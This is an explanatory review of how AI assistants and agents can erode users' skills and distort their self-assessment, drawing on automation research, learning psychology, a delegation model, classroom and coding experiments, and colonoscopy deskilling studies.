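# How AI agents can hand control back and give feedback that preserves users' skills and accurate self-assessment

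## Why assisted work can weaken skill and self-knowledge

AI assistants answer questions and draft work on request. AI agents carry out whole multi-step tasks, such as finding a fault in a program, fixing it and testing the fix. Both can help people produce more and better work, but they can also leave people less able to do the work alone or to judge how well they would do it. To prevent this, psychologists, teachers and engineers have proposed that agents hand part of a task back to the user, or help less as the user's ability grows. They have also proposed that people practise regularly without AI and get feedback on how much they delegate and how accurately they rate themselves.

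Suppose a programmer maintains the payment system of an online shop. For a year and a half, a coding agent has completed every task she has given it. She describes a change, the agent writes the code and runs the tests, and she reads the result and approves it. One evening the shop starts charging some customers twice. The agent proposes two fixes, and both fail. She had always assumed she could find a fault like this herself, but now she has to do it in code she approved but did not write, using a kind of reasoning she last practised eighteen months ago.

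The programmer is invented, but real programmers worry about the same problem. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, found both productivity gains and concern about losing skills (Anthropic, 2025).

### Three quantities that can come apart

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI's help available, and the programmer's was excellent. Unaided performance is how well the same person does a comparable task without the AI. The programmer's unaided performance was unknown because she had done nothing for eighteen months that would reveal it. Her belief about her unaided performance was distinct from the performance itself, and that belief let her keep delegating without concern.

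Two measures describe how good such a belief is. Self-assessment bias is estimated performance minus actual performance, so a positive value means overestimation. If the programmer expects to fix eight out of ten comparable faults alone and fixes five, her bias is plus three. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. Suppose she was 95 per cent sure of each of the five fixes that worked and 65 per cent sure of each of the five that failed. Those figures add up to her overestimate of eight, but she was less sure of the fixes that failed, so she would know when to call a colleague. Another programmer who was 50 per cent sure of every fix and got five right would have no bias but would not know which fixes to check.

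### The ironies of automation

The worry that automation weakens skill is older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control, while human operators monitored them and stepped in when something went wrong. Designers had automated the work partly because they thought people were unreliable, yet they left people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including handling emergencies.

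Bainbridge argued that manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. Knowledge also weakens without use, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked.

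Here, a handover occurs when the system passes all or part of a task to the user, and a takeover is a handover forced because the system has failed, stopped or reached its limits. A takeover happens when the process is already going wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation, but the user now has less skill. It also comes without warning. Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator in a takeover has no time to do this.

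Watching does little to help, since even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants then in use relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people have the fewest chances to act in them.

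Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on studies of process control, and some of the skills it discusses, such as timing a manual adjustment, are very different from reading code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, nevertheless apply the argument to AI agents, citing reports that developers become "cognitively distant from the code they must review". They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They respond that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a multi-step plan is already running. This is a good case that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't establish whether people can learn to do it well. Much of the evidence on agents so far consists of users' own reports.

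### Why good performance misleads

Bainbridge's argument explains why the programmer's skill faded, but not her confidence. Research on learning offers an explanation for that. Psychologists distinguish performance, which anyone can observe during practice, from learning, the lasting change that practice is meant to produce. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments and found that either can occur without the other. In some experiments, the conditions that produced the most errors during practice also produced the most learning.

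*Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes a classic experiment in which people practised three movement patterns, each of which meant knocking down three of six small barriers in a set order. One group finished all 18 trials of a pattern before starting the next, and the other practised the patterns in random order. The first group improved faster, but on a random-order test ten days later it seemed to have learned virtually nothing, while the group with mixed practice did far better. In a later experiment with keystroke patterns, people also predicted how they would do on a test the next day. Those who had practised one pattern at a time markedly overestimated their scores, while those with mixed practice predicted theirs quite closely.

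Bjork and Bjork explain such results by distinguishing two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it is tied to everything else the person knows. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength, which recent exposure and helpful cues can raise temporarily. Storage strength slows later forgetting. A learner who takes easy recall as a sign of lasting learning will prefer the worse way of practising, and Bjork (1999) warned that learners' own performance can mislead them this way.

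Desirable difficulties are conditions that slow practice down but strengthen learning, such as spacing sessions out, mixing topics, varying the setting and taking tests instead of rereading. They help only learners who know enough to overcome them. The one most relevant to AI use is producing an answer instead of receiving it, which has a lasting benefit called the generation effect. Bjork and Bjork write that when you look up something you could have worked out, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". A failed attempt at a test also shows learners what they have not understood.

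Applying these results to AI requires an inference. In the movement experiment, everyone did all of their own practice, and only the order differed. The programmer did almost no practice, and the smooth results she saw were largely the agent's, so they were even weaker evidence of her own ability than easy practice would have been. Experiments with AI are needed to test whether people see an AI's success as their own.

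### The delegation loop

Less practice and less self-knowledge would be a contained problem if people delegated a constant share of their work. The concern is that each act of delegation makes the next more attractive:

1. The programmer hands over a task because the agent will do it faster or better than she would.
2. She does not practise the reasoning that the task called for, so her skill stands still or fades.
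3. She makes no mistakes of her own either. A wrong guess about the cause of a fault would have shown her where her understanding stopped. Without it, her picture of herself rests on old memories and on the agent's successes.
4. When the next task arrives, the agent compares more favourably with her than it did before, or she feels less sure of herself. She hands that task over too.

Overconfidence can also perpetuate the loss of skill, because a user who believes she could return to manual work at any time sees no reason to practise it.

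*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) presents a theoretical model of much the same loop, starting with AI that becomes cheaper, quicker and easier to use. The evidence for the separate links is uneven. UC Santa Cruz (2016), in *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling*, reported an experiment in which one group answered a set of questions from memory and another had to use the internet. Both groups then answered easier questions and could choose whether to use the internet. The people who had used it before were more likely to use it again, even when that meant getting off a sofa to use an old, slow iPod touch. So reliance can become a habit, but the result does not show that anyone had become worse at remembering.

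Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put the loop into mathematics. A person has a skill θ between 0 and 1 and delegates a share p of many similar tasks to an AI of skill a. Two equations describe how skill and reliance change over time:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the upper equation, the first term in the square brackets is learning from independent work, which is larger when the person does more alone and has more left to learn. The second term is decay, which grows with delegation, and Δ sets its strength. In the lower equation, the squared terms are the expected losses in quality when the person or the AI does the task. Reliance rises whenever the person's expected loss is larger than the AI's, and κ sets how fast. The factors outside the brackets keep both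 quantities between 0 and 1.

If people always delegate the same share of tasks, p, their skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ at 2 and 30 per cent of tasks delegated, skill settles at about 0.54, which is a substantial but stable loss. If reliance changes in response to performance, people end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation, depending on where they started.

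In one example, the AI has a skill of 0.5, the learner has a skill of 0.4, and κ is 3. If she begins by delegating 20 per cent of her tasks, then under the equations her skill passes the AI's and she gradually stops delegating. If she begins at 30 per cent, her skill rises to about 0.43 and then declines towards zero. Her output is at first better than it would have been without the AI, so she can't see the decline coming from her early results. With a more capable AI, a wider range of starting points leads to lost skill.

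The model's extreme outcomes depend a good deal on simplifying assumptions. The main version sets the skill of someone who never practises at zero and assumes that people learn nothing from delegated work. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show the general shape of the process and have not fitted it to data, although the two-outcome pattern persisted when they varied the assumptions. The main version is probably too optimistic in assuming that learners compare the AI's results with an accurate measure of their own unaided performance, which a programmer who delegates everything does not have. The contrast between fixed and responsive delegation is useful because it traces the danger to the link between reliance and skill, which a designer can try to break without taking the AI away.

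### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and giving it up

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had. In the study of work, the word can also mean managers deliberately shifting tasks to less skilled and cheaper labour, but it is not used that way here. Deskilling is also different from never acquiring a skill. For example, Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to write code with a programming library that none of them knew, so the skill at stake was one they had yet to learn. To show deskilling, researchers need to know how well people did before they relied on AI. They need a comparison group that learned without AI if they want to show that people failed to learn.

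People can sensibly let other skills go. Few drivers of automatic cars need to change gear by hand. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that erosion becomes a problem when workers are still accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in. They studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on its software's automated functions. When the firm switched to a less automated program, its accountants could not carry out one of their own accounting processes. Workers and managers can miss the erosion until something like this happens. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that the erosion stays hidden because routine work remains acceptable while the ability to cope with the unexpected weakens.

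People can usually regain a lost skill, and they relearn it faster than they first learned it, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. But relearning takes time, which people may not have when they have to take over from an agent. A programmer who could work her way back into the code in a free week can't do that while customers are being charged twice.

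Passing mental work to a tool is not harmful in itself either. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines as using physical action to change what a task demands of the mind, so as to reduce the effort. An everyday example is setting a reminder on a phone. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that reminders can cut memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. Offloading also frees the mind for other things. People remember less as a result, according to *Consequences of cognitive offloading: Boosting performance but diminishing memory*, but for an appointment that is usually an acceptable loss.

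Sceptics also point out that Socrates feared writing would make people forgetful, and that similar alarms about calculators and search engines proved largely unfounded. Margondai and colleagues reply that a calculator replaced one narrow function, whereas AI can replace the analysis and judgement that people used such tools to support. They also argue that companies often design AI products to keep people using them, and that a system that adapts to its user is learning about someone who is practising less. Their point about the range of skills AI can replace seems the strongest, because it holds whatever the business model. But it shows only that more skills are at risk, and Margondai and colleagues themselves call the evidence of actual decline "convergent rather than conclusive".

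The effect of assistance therefore depends largely on what a person offloads. Answer offloading means asking the AI for the complete answer, so the person doesn't practise working it out. That is efficient for a programmer who will never need the skill, but for one who is still learning, or who must take over when the agent fails, the practice was the most important part of the task.

### Who does the work, and what the user learns about it

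Designers can intervene by changing who does which part of the work. An agent might stop short of the final step and hand it over, or a machine might share control with its user, so that both act on the same controls at the same time. Help can also fade as the person shows that they can do without it. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues note in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) that both teachers and AI systems struggle to judge when to withdraw support. One useful sign is take-up, evidence that the person has used the last piece of help to resolve the difficulty. Employers can also schedule work without the AI for people who already have the skill.

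Designers can also change what the user is told. Metacognitive feedback is information that helps people monitor their own thinking, including how they use the AI. It might show the programmer that she has delegated every debugging task since spring, or compare her estimate of her ability with her actual score. Measuring whether any benefit lasts requires a retention test, which is an unaided test given after a delay.

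The second approach, feedback, depends partly on the first, because no one can tell the programmer how well she debugs alone unless she sometimes does.

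## What happens to performance when AI help is removed

The most direct way to find out how well someone works without AI is to take the AI away and test them. Researchers also need a comparison group that never had the AI, because people get better with practice and worse with fatigue whatever tools they use. If that group practises unaided while the others get help, a lower score among the AI users could mean that they lost some ability, or only that they missed the practice.

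### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which progressed from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems and lost it without warning before the last three. The comparison group did all 15 alone. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the result.

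Participants could skip any problem. Since wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up rather than of lacking the ability. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions. These are the results for the final three problems, which everyone did without AI:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
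|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But such people could pass this check in the AI group by copying answers. Together with an attention check, it removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group.

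For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 667 people and used three easy problems, given before the AI appeared, to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the comparison group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked solutions it had already seen, and removed it when they removed the AI, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in solve rates shrank to six points, which is small but statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

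The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner therefore comes mostly from the reading experiment, in which 201 people answered five practice questions and then three more alone. Its design was closer to the second experiment's, and the difference in skipping was clear (p = 0.008). But participants in these experiments gained nothing by persisting. Someone who skips a fraction problem when paid a flat fee might work much harder on a fault that is costing her employer money.

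At the end of the second experiment, about 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent said they had not used it. Those who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as the comparison group.

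Getting answers may do harm that getting hints does not, but people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. Someone who found three-step fractions hard, or who wanted to finish quickly, would be more likely to ask for answers and also more likely to fail or skip problems later. The groups had similar scores on the three opening problems, but those were too easy to show who could manage harder ones. The strongest evidence that the groups differed comes from the people who ignored the assistant. They solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the comparison group, although both had done every earlier problem without AI.

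### Answers and hints in a school

Researchers have to assign kinds of help at random to separate the effect of getting answers from the effect of choosing to get them. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial that came close to this, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

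In each session, students first practised on problems and then worked without AI. During practice, one group had only the textbook and their notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a tutor much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but gave teacher-designed hints and avoided handing over solutions.

Both tutors raised performance during practice, GPT Base by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, which students took without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI help. (These are relative changes, so a 17 per cent reduction would turn an average mark of 60 into about 50.) The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed that loss, but despite their large gain in practice, its users scored close to classmates who had worked from the textbook.

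The students did not choose their tutor, so this is better evidence than the split in Liu and colleagues' data that the form of help matters. But GPT Tutor both withheld solutions and offered hints written by people who knew the course, and either feature could have protected learning. The exam also came soon after practice, so it did not measure how much any of the groups remembered later in the year.

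### Learning a new programming library

Fractions and school mathematics are quite different from the work of a professional who uses AI every day. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the Anthropic experiment, in which 52 software developers used Trio, an unfamiliar library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half of the developers had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

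The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15 per cent of the available marks, though the paper also gives the gap as 17 per cent. The AI users did not finish significantly faster on average, although all of them completed both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI had more errors to fix during the tasks, typically three compared with one for the AI users.

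Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
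| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who handed debugging over to the AI had the lowest quiz scores and were also the slowest. Those who asked it only about concepts scored much higher than those who delegated everything, and took barely longer. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, which suggests that slowing users down does little good unless it also makes them think.

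These groups are tiny, and the developers were not randomly assigned to them. Someone who struggles with a new library is likely to need more help with errors and do badly on the quiz, even if the help itself has no effect on learning. The comparison between the two randomly assigned halves is much more reliable, although with 26 people in each, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 4.15 points. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which need less input from them. An experiment with 54 students using a coding agent comes closer to testing that.

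Shen and Tamkin's trial runs also showed that it is hard to keep people from using AI in unaided tests. On the first platform, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use AI in the unaided parts of their study, and any cheating could have widened or narrowed the gaps they found.

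### A gain that lasted a week

Access to AI does not always lower unaided scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 210 students at Middlebury College in the United States into computer labs. The students had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, and the rest could not. Proctors watched both groups.

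On a five-question test straight afterwards, without AI, the students with access scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. The gain was 0.25 standard deviations. About a week later, 204 of the students took a longer test with new questions, again without AI, and the gain was 0.27 standard deviations. The experiment is unusual in testing retention, as Contractor and Reyes noted that few of the 20 papers they surveyed on AI and learning had measured delayed outcomes.

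Gains differed from the average depending on students' college grades. Those with the lowest grades gained the most at first (0.40 standard deviations), but almost none of that gain remained a week later (0.03). Those with the highest grades gained modestly on the day and more by the second test. These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that an immediate gain may not last, particularly for the people whom AI seems to help most.

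The main result warrants caution, partly because five multiple-choice questions are a coarse measure. Contractor and Reyes also found that students allowed to use AI while studying were more likely to break the rules during the test, which may have inflated their scores.

One likely reason these students gained when the others lost is what they asked the AI to do. Contractor and Reyes examined the conversation logs and found that students most often asked it to explain concepts. Students with access spent about 10 per cent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. The test covered the topic, so the AI could do some of the writing without doing the part that the test would measure. In the fraction experiments, by contrast, people who typed "answer?" had the AI do the same work that came up again three minutes later.

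This explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it across the studies, which also differ in their tasks, participants and AI models. Four of the papers in Contractor and Reyes's survey were similar enough to compare, and their estimates range from a loss of 0.19 standard deviations, in the Turkish school, to a gain of 0.42. Maier and colleagues found no effect of AI access. Shen and Tamkin cite another study in which AI improved people's posts, emails and performance reviews, but not the writing they then did alone.

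### Doctors who already had the skill

The experiments so far mostly involve people who were practising or learning, so they provide little evidence about deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates tend to get less bowel cancer later.

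In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

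Although the AI system was switched on and off by date, the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and no group of doctors carried on without AI. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore look like an effect of AI. The patients changed, for example. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The drop persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they had no recorded reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases, so they could not fully adjust for who was coming in and why. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

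Chance may also have played a part. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, and at one of them the rate dropped 12 percentage points from 39.7 per cent. Some of that may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

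With the AI on, the same doctors detected adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, also down from 28.4 per cent before they had any AI, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This is perhaps the most puzzling result, because AI raises detection in randomized trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had already weakened the detection skills of doctors in the groups without it. It is at least as plausible that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would also account for some of the apparent deskilling.

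Letters in the same journal offered other readings of the study. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors with reliable AI may redirect their attention, for instance from scanning each frame to exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI.

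The closest thing to a replication did not find a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not require laboratory confirmation that the polyp is an adenoma. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent. After adjustment, neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI.

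"No significant change" does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24 per cent reduction in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent increase. The Polish study's central estimate, a 31 per cent reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma, lies outside that range, but its interval includes reductions as small as 11 per cent, so a small effect would be compatible with both studies. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because they were still gaining experience over the roughly two years of the study, which could have hidden a loss, and because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

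Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If AI makes doctors less watchful only while they are used to having it, the effect would fade after they stop using it.

A Japanese study counts against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of the examination rooms at one centre and tracked detection for three years, using 4,712 matched patients. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. This study was not randomized either, and doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

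A stable detection rate doesn't guarantee that doctors are still finding the growths that matter most. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, pointed out that doctors working without AI had found significantly more of the larger adenomas, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggested that AI may draw attention towards trivial growths. This evidence concerns performance with AI, rather than after it is removed.

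### Minutes of help and months of exposure

The short experiments and the colonoscopy studies probably measure different things, although they are often cited together as evidence that AI erodes skill. People don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, so if AI made participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments do worse, the cause must be something quicker than forgetting. The participants had missed a warm-up that the comparison group got, and the sudden return to doing the work themselves may have put them off. Liu and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive.

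An effect like that might wear off by the next morning or build up with daily use. Liu and colleagues worry that it builds up, but their data cannot show which happens. An immediate test also cannot show how much people learned, because the comparison group had just done a run of similar problems, which may have raised its scores only briefly. A retention test a week later might have shown a smaller or larger gap.

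Forgetting through disuse is more plausible over months, but the Polish doctors are a poor example of it. After the AI arrived, they still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the study without it. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so it would be surprising if disuse had cut their detection rate by a fifth in three months when they were still working without AI almost half the time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' explanation than to Bainbridge's account of manual skills decaying in operators who only watch.

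Longer exposure to AI does not necessarily have a larger effect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, but it pooled several kinds of assessment, so it is weak evidence about unaided performance. Early exposure may even help trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed better independent colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and included only six people.

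None of these studies tested people in the position of a programmer who has delegated every task for eighteen months. The randomized experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the doctors used AI for months but never stopped practising. To measure the effect of such long delegation, researchers would have to test experienced people before they start delegating, randomly assign some to keep working unaided, and test everyone again months later. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomized crossover trials in colonoscopy, where each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order.

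## How AI help distorts people's judgement of themselves

The Turkish students who did worse in their exam after using GPT Base did not notice, so people can miss even a recent loss. Researchers test whether AI distorts people's judgement of their own performance by comparing how well people think they did with how well they actually did. The results depend a good deal on whether the researchers ask about work done with the AI or without it.

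### Measuring bias and sensitivity

Researchers usually ask people to rate their confidence after each answer, to estimate at the end how many answers they got right, or both. Suppose someone answers four questions. She is 90 and 60 per cent confident in the two answers she gets right, and 80 and 50 per cent confident in the two she gets wrong. Her average confidence is 70 per cent and she got 50 per cent right, so her self-assessment bias is +20 percentage points.

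To measure her metacognitive sensitivity, researchers pair each correct answer with each wrong one and check whether she was more confident of the correct one. She was 90 and 60 per cent confident of her correct answers, and 80 and 50 per cent confident of her wrong ones. The 90 is higher than both 80 and 50, but the 60 is higher only than 50, so she ranked three of the four pairs correctly and scores 0.75. Statisticians call this score the area under the curve, or AUC. Someone who is always more confident of correct answers than of wrong ones scores 1, and someone whose confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is correct scores about 0.5.

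The two measures are independent. If she lowered every rating by 20 points, her bias would disappear but her AUC would still be 0.75.

### Overestimating a score achieved with AI

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window, and participants had to use ChatGPT at least once before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many problems they had solved with the AI.

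A second experiment, with 452 people, added a comparison group that worked without AI. Both groups were told that they would earn a bonus if their estimate was close to their real score.

| Group | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | +3.5 | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | +3.8 | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | +3.9 | 0.61 |

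AI clearly raised scores. In an earlier study, 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without it, about the same as the new comparison group. The AI users also overestimated their scores by nearly four points, even when promised a bonus. The second experiment was a weak test of whether incentives help, because the bonus was only 50 pence and everyone was offered it.

In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores by about as much as people with it, because AI raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. Sensitivity was equally poor in both groups. The first experiment found a larger bias with AI, but its participants had to be compared with those in the earlier study. The second experiment is a fairer comparison, although Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.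 On this evidence, AI improved people's test scores without changing how well they judged their own performance.

The AI users were also judging their combined work with ChatGPT, not what they could do alone. Their mistake may have been mostly that they overestimated ChatGPT. It solved an average of 13.65 of the 20 problems when Fernandes and colleagues ran it by itself, but participants in the first experiment guessed afterwards that it would solve an average of 17.7. (A few impossible answers above 20 seem to have raised that second average slightly.) About 59 per cent of them described relying heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does that and believes the AI gets nearly 18 right will expect to score nearly 18.

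Fernandes and colleagues also asked these participants how many problems they could solve without AI. The average answer was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 after it. No one tested them without AI, so we can't tell how accurate these estimates were, but they would be about two points too high if the participants resembled the people in the earlier study. Participants spent an average of 42 minutes on the study, most of it working with ChatGPT, but this did not raise their estimates of their unaided ability.

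People who said they understood the technology better overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That wording is too strong, because the correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so one accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, and those who overestimated their scores may well have overestimated their literacy too.

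### Does AI remove the Dunning-Kruger pattern?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that recognising a good answer takes much the same skills as producing one. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that this pattern disappears when people use AI, contrary to the popular worry that AI strengthens it by giving novices polished work to be proud of.

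Critics think the original Dunning-Kruger pattern may be largely a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses 14 out of 20, whatever they really scored. People who scored 8 overestimated by six points, and people who scored 17 underestimated by three. A graph of these results would show the same pattern, even though everyone has equally little insight. The lowest scorers also include more than their share of people who had a bad day, and if those people base their guesses on their usual ability, the guesses will look inflated.

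Fernandes and colleagues tried to deal with this by fitting a statistical model to everyone's scores and estimates at once:

expected share of problems solved = Φ(θ)

expected estimate of that share = Φ((θ + b)/σ)

Here θ is a person's skill at the task, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias b raises or lowers everyone's estimate. The noise σ determines how closely estimates follow skill. If σ is 1, estimates vary as much as skill does. If σ is well above 1, estimates bunch together and the weakest performers overestimate the most. Fernandes and colleagues call a positive b with a σ above 1 a Dunning-Kruger effect.

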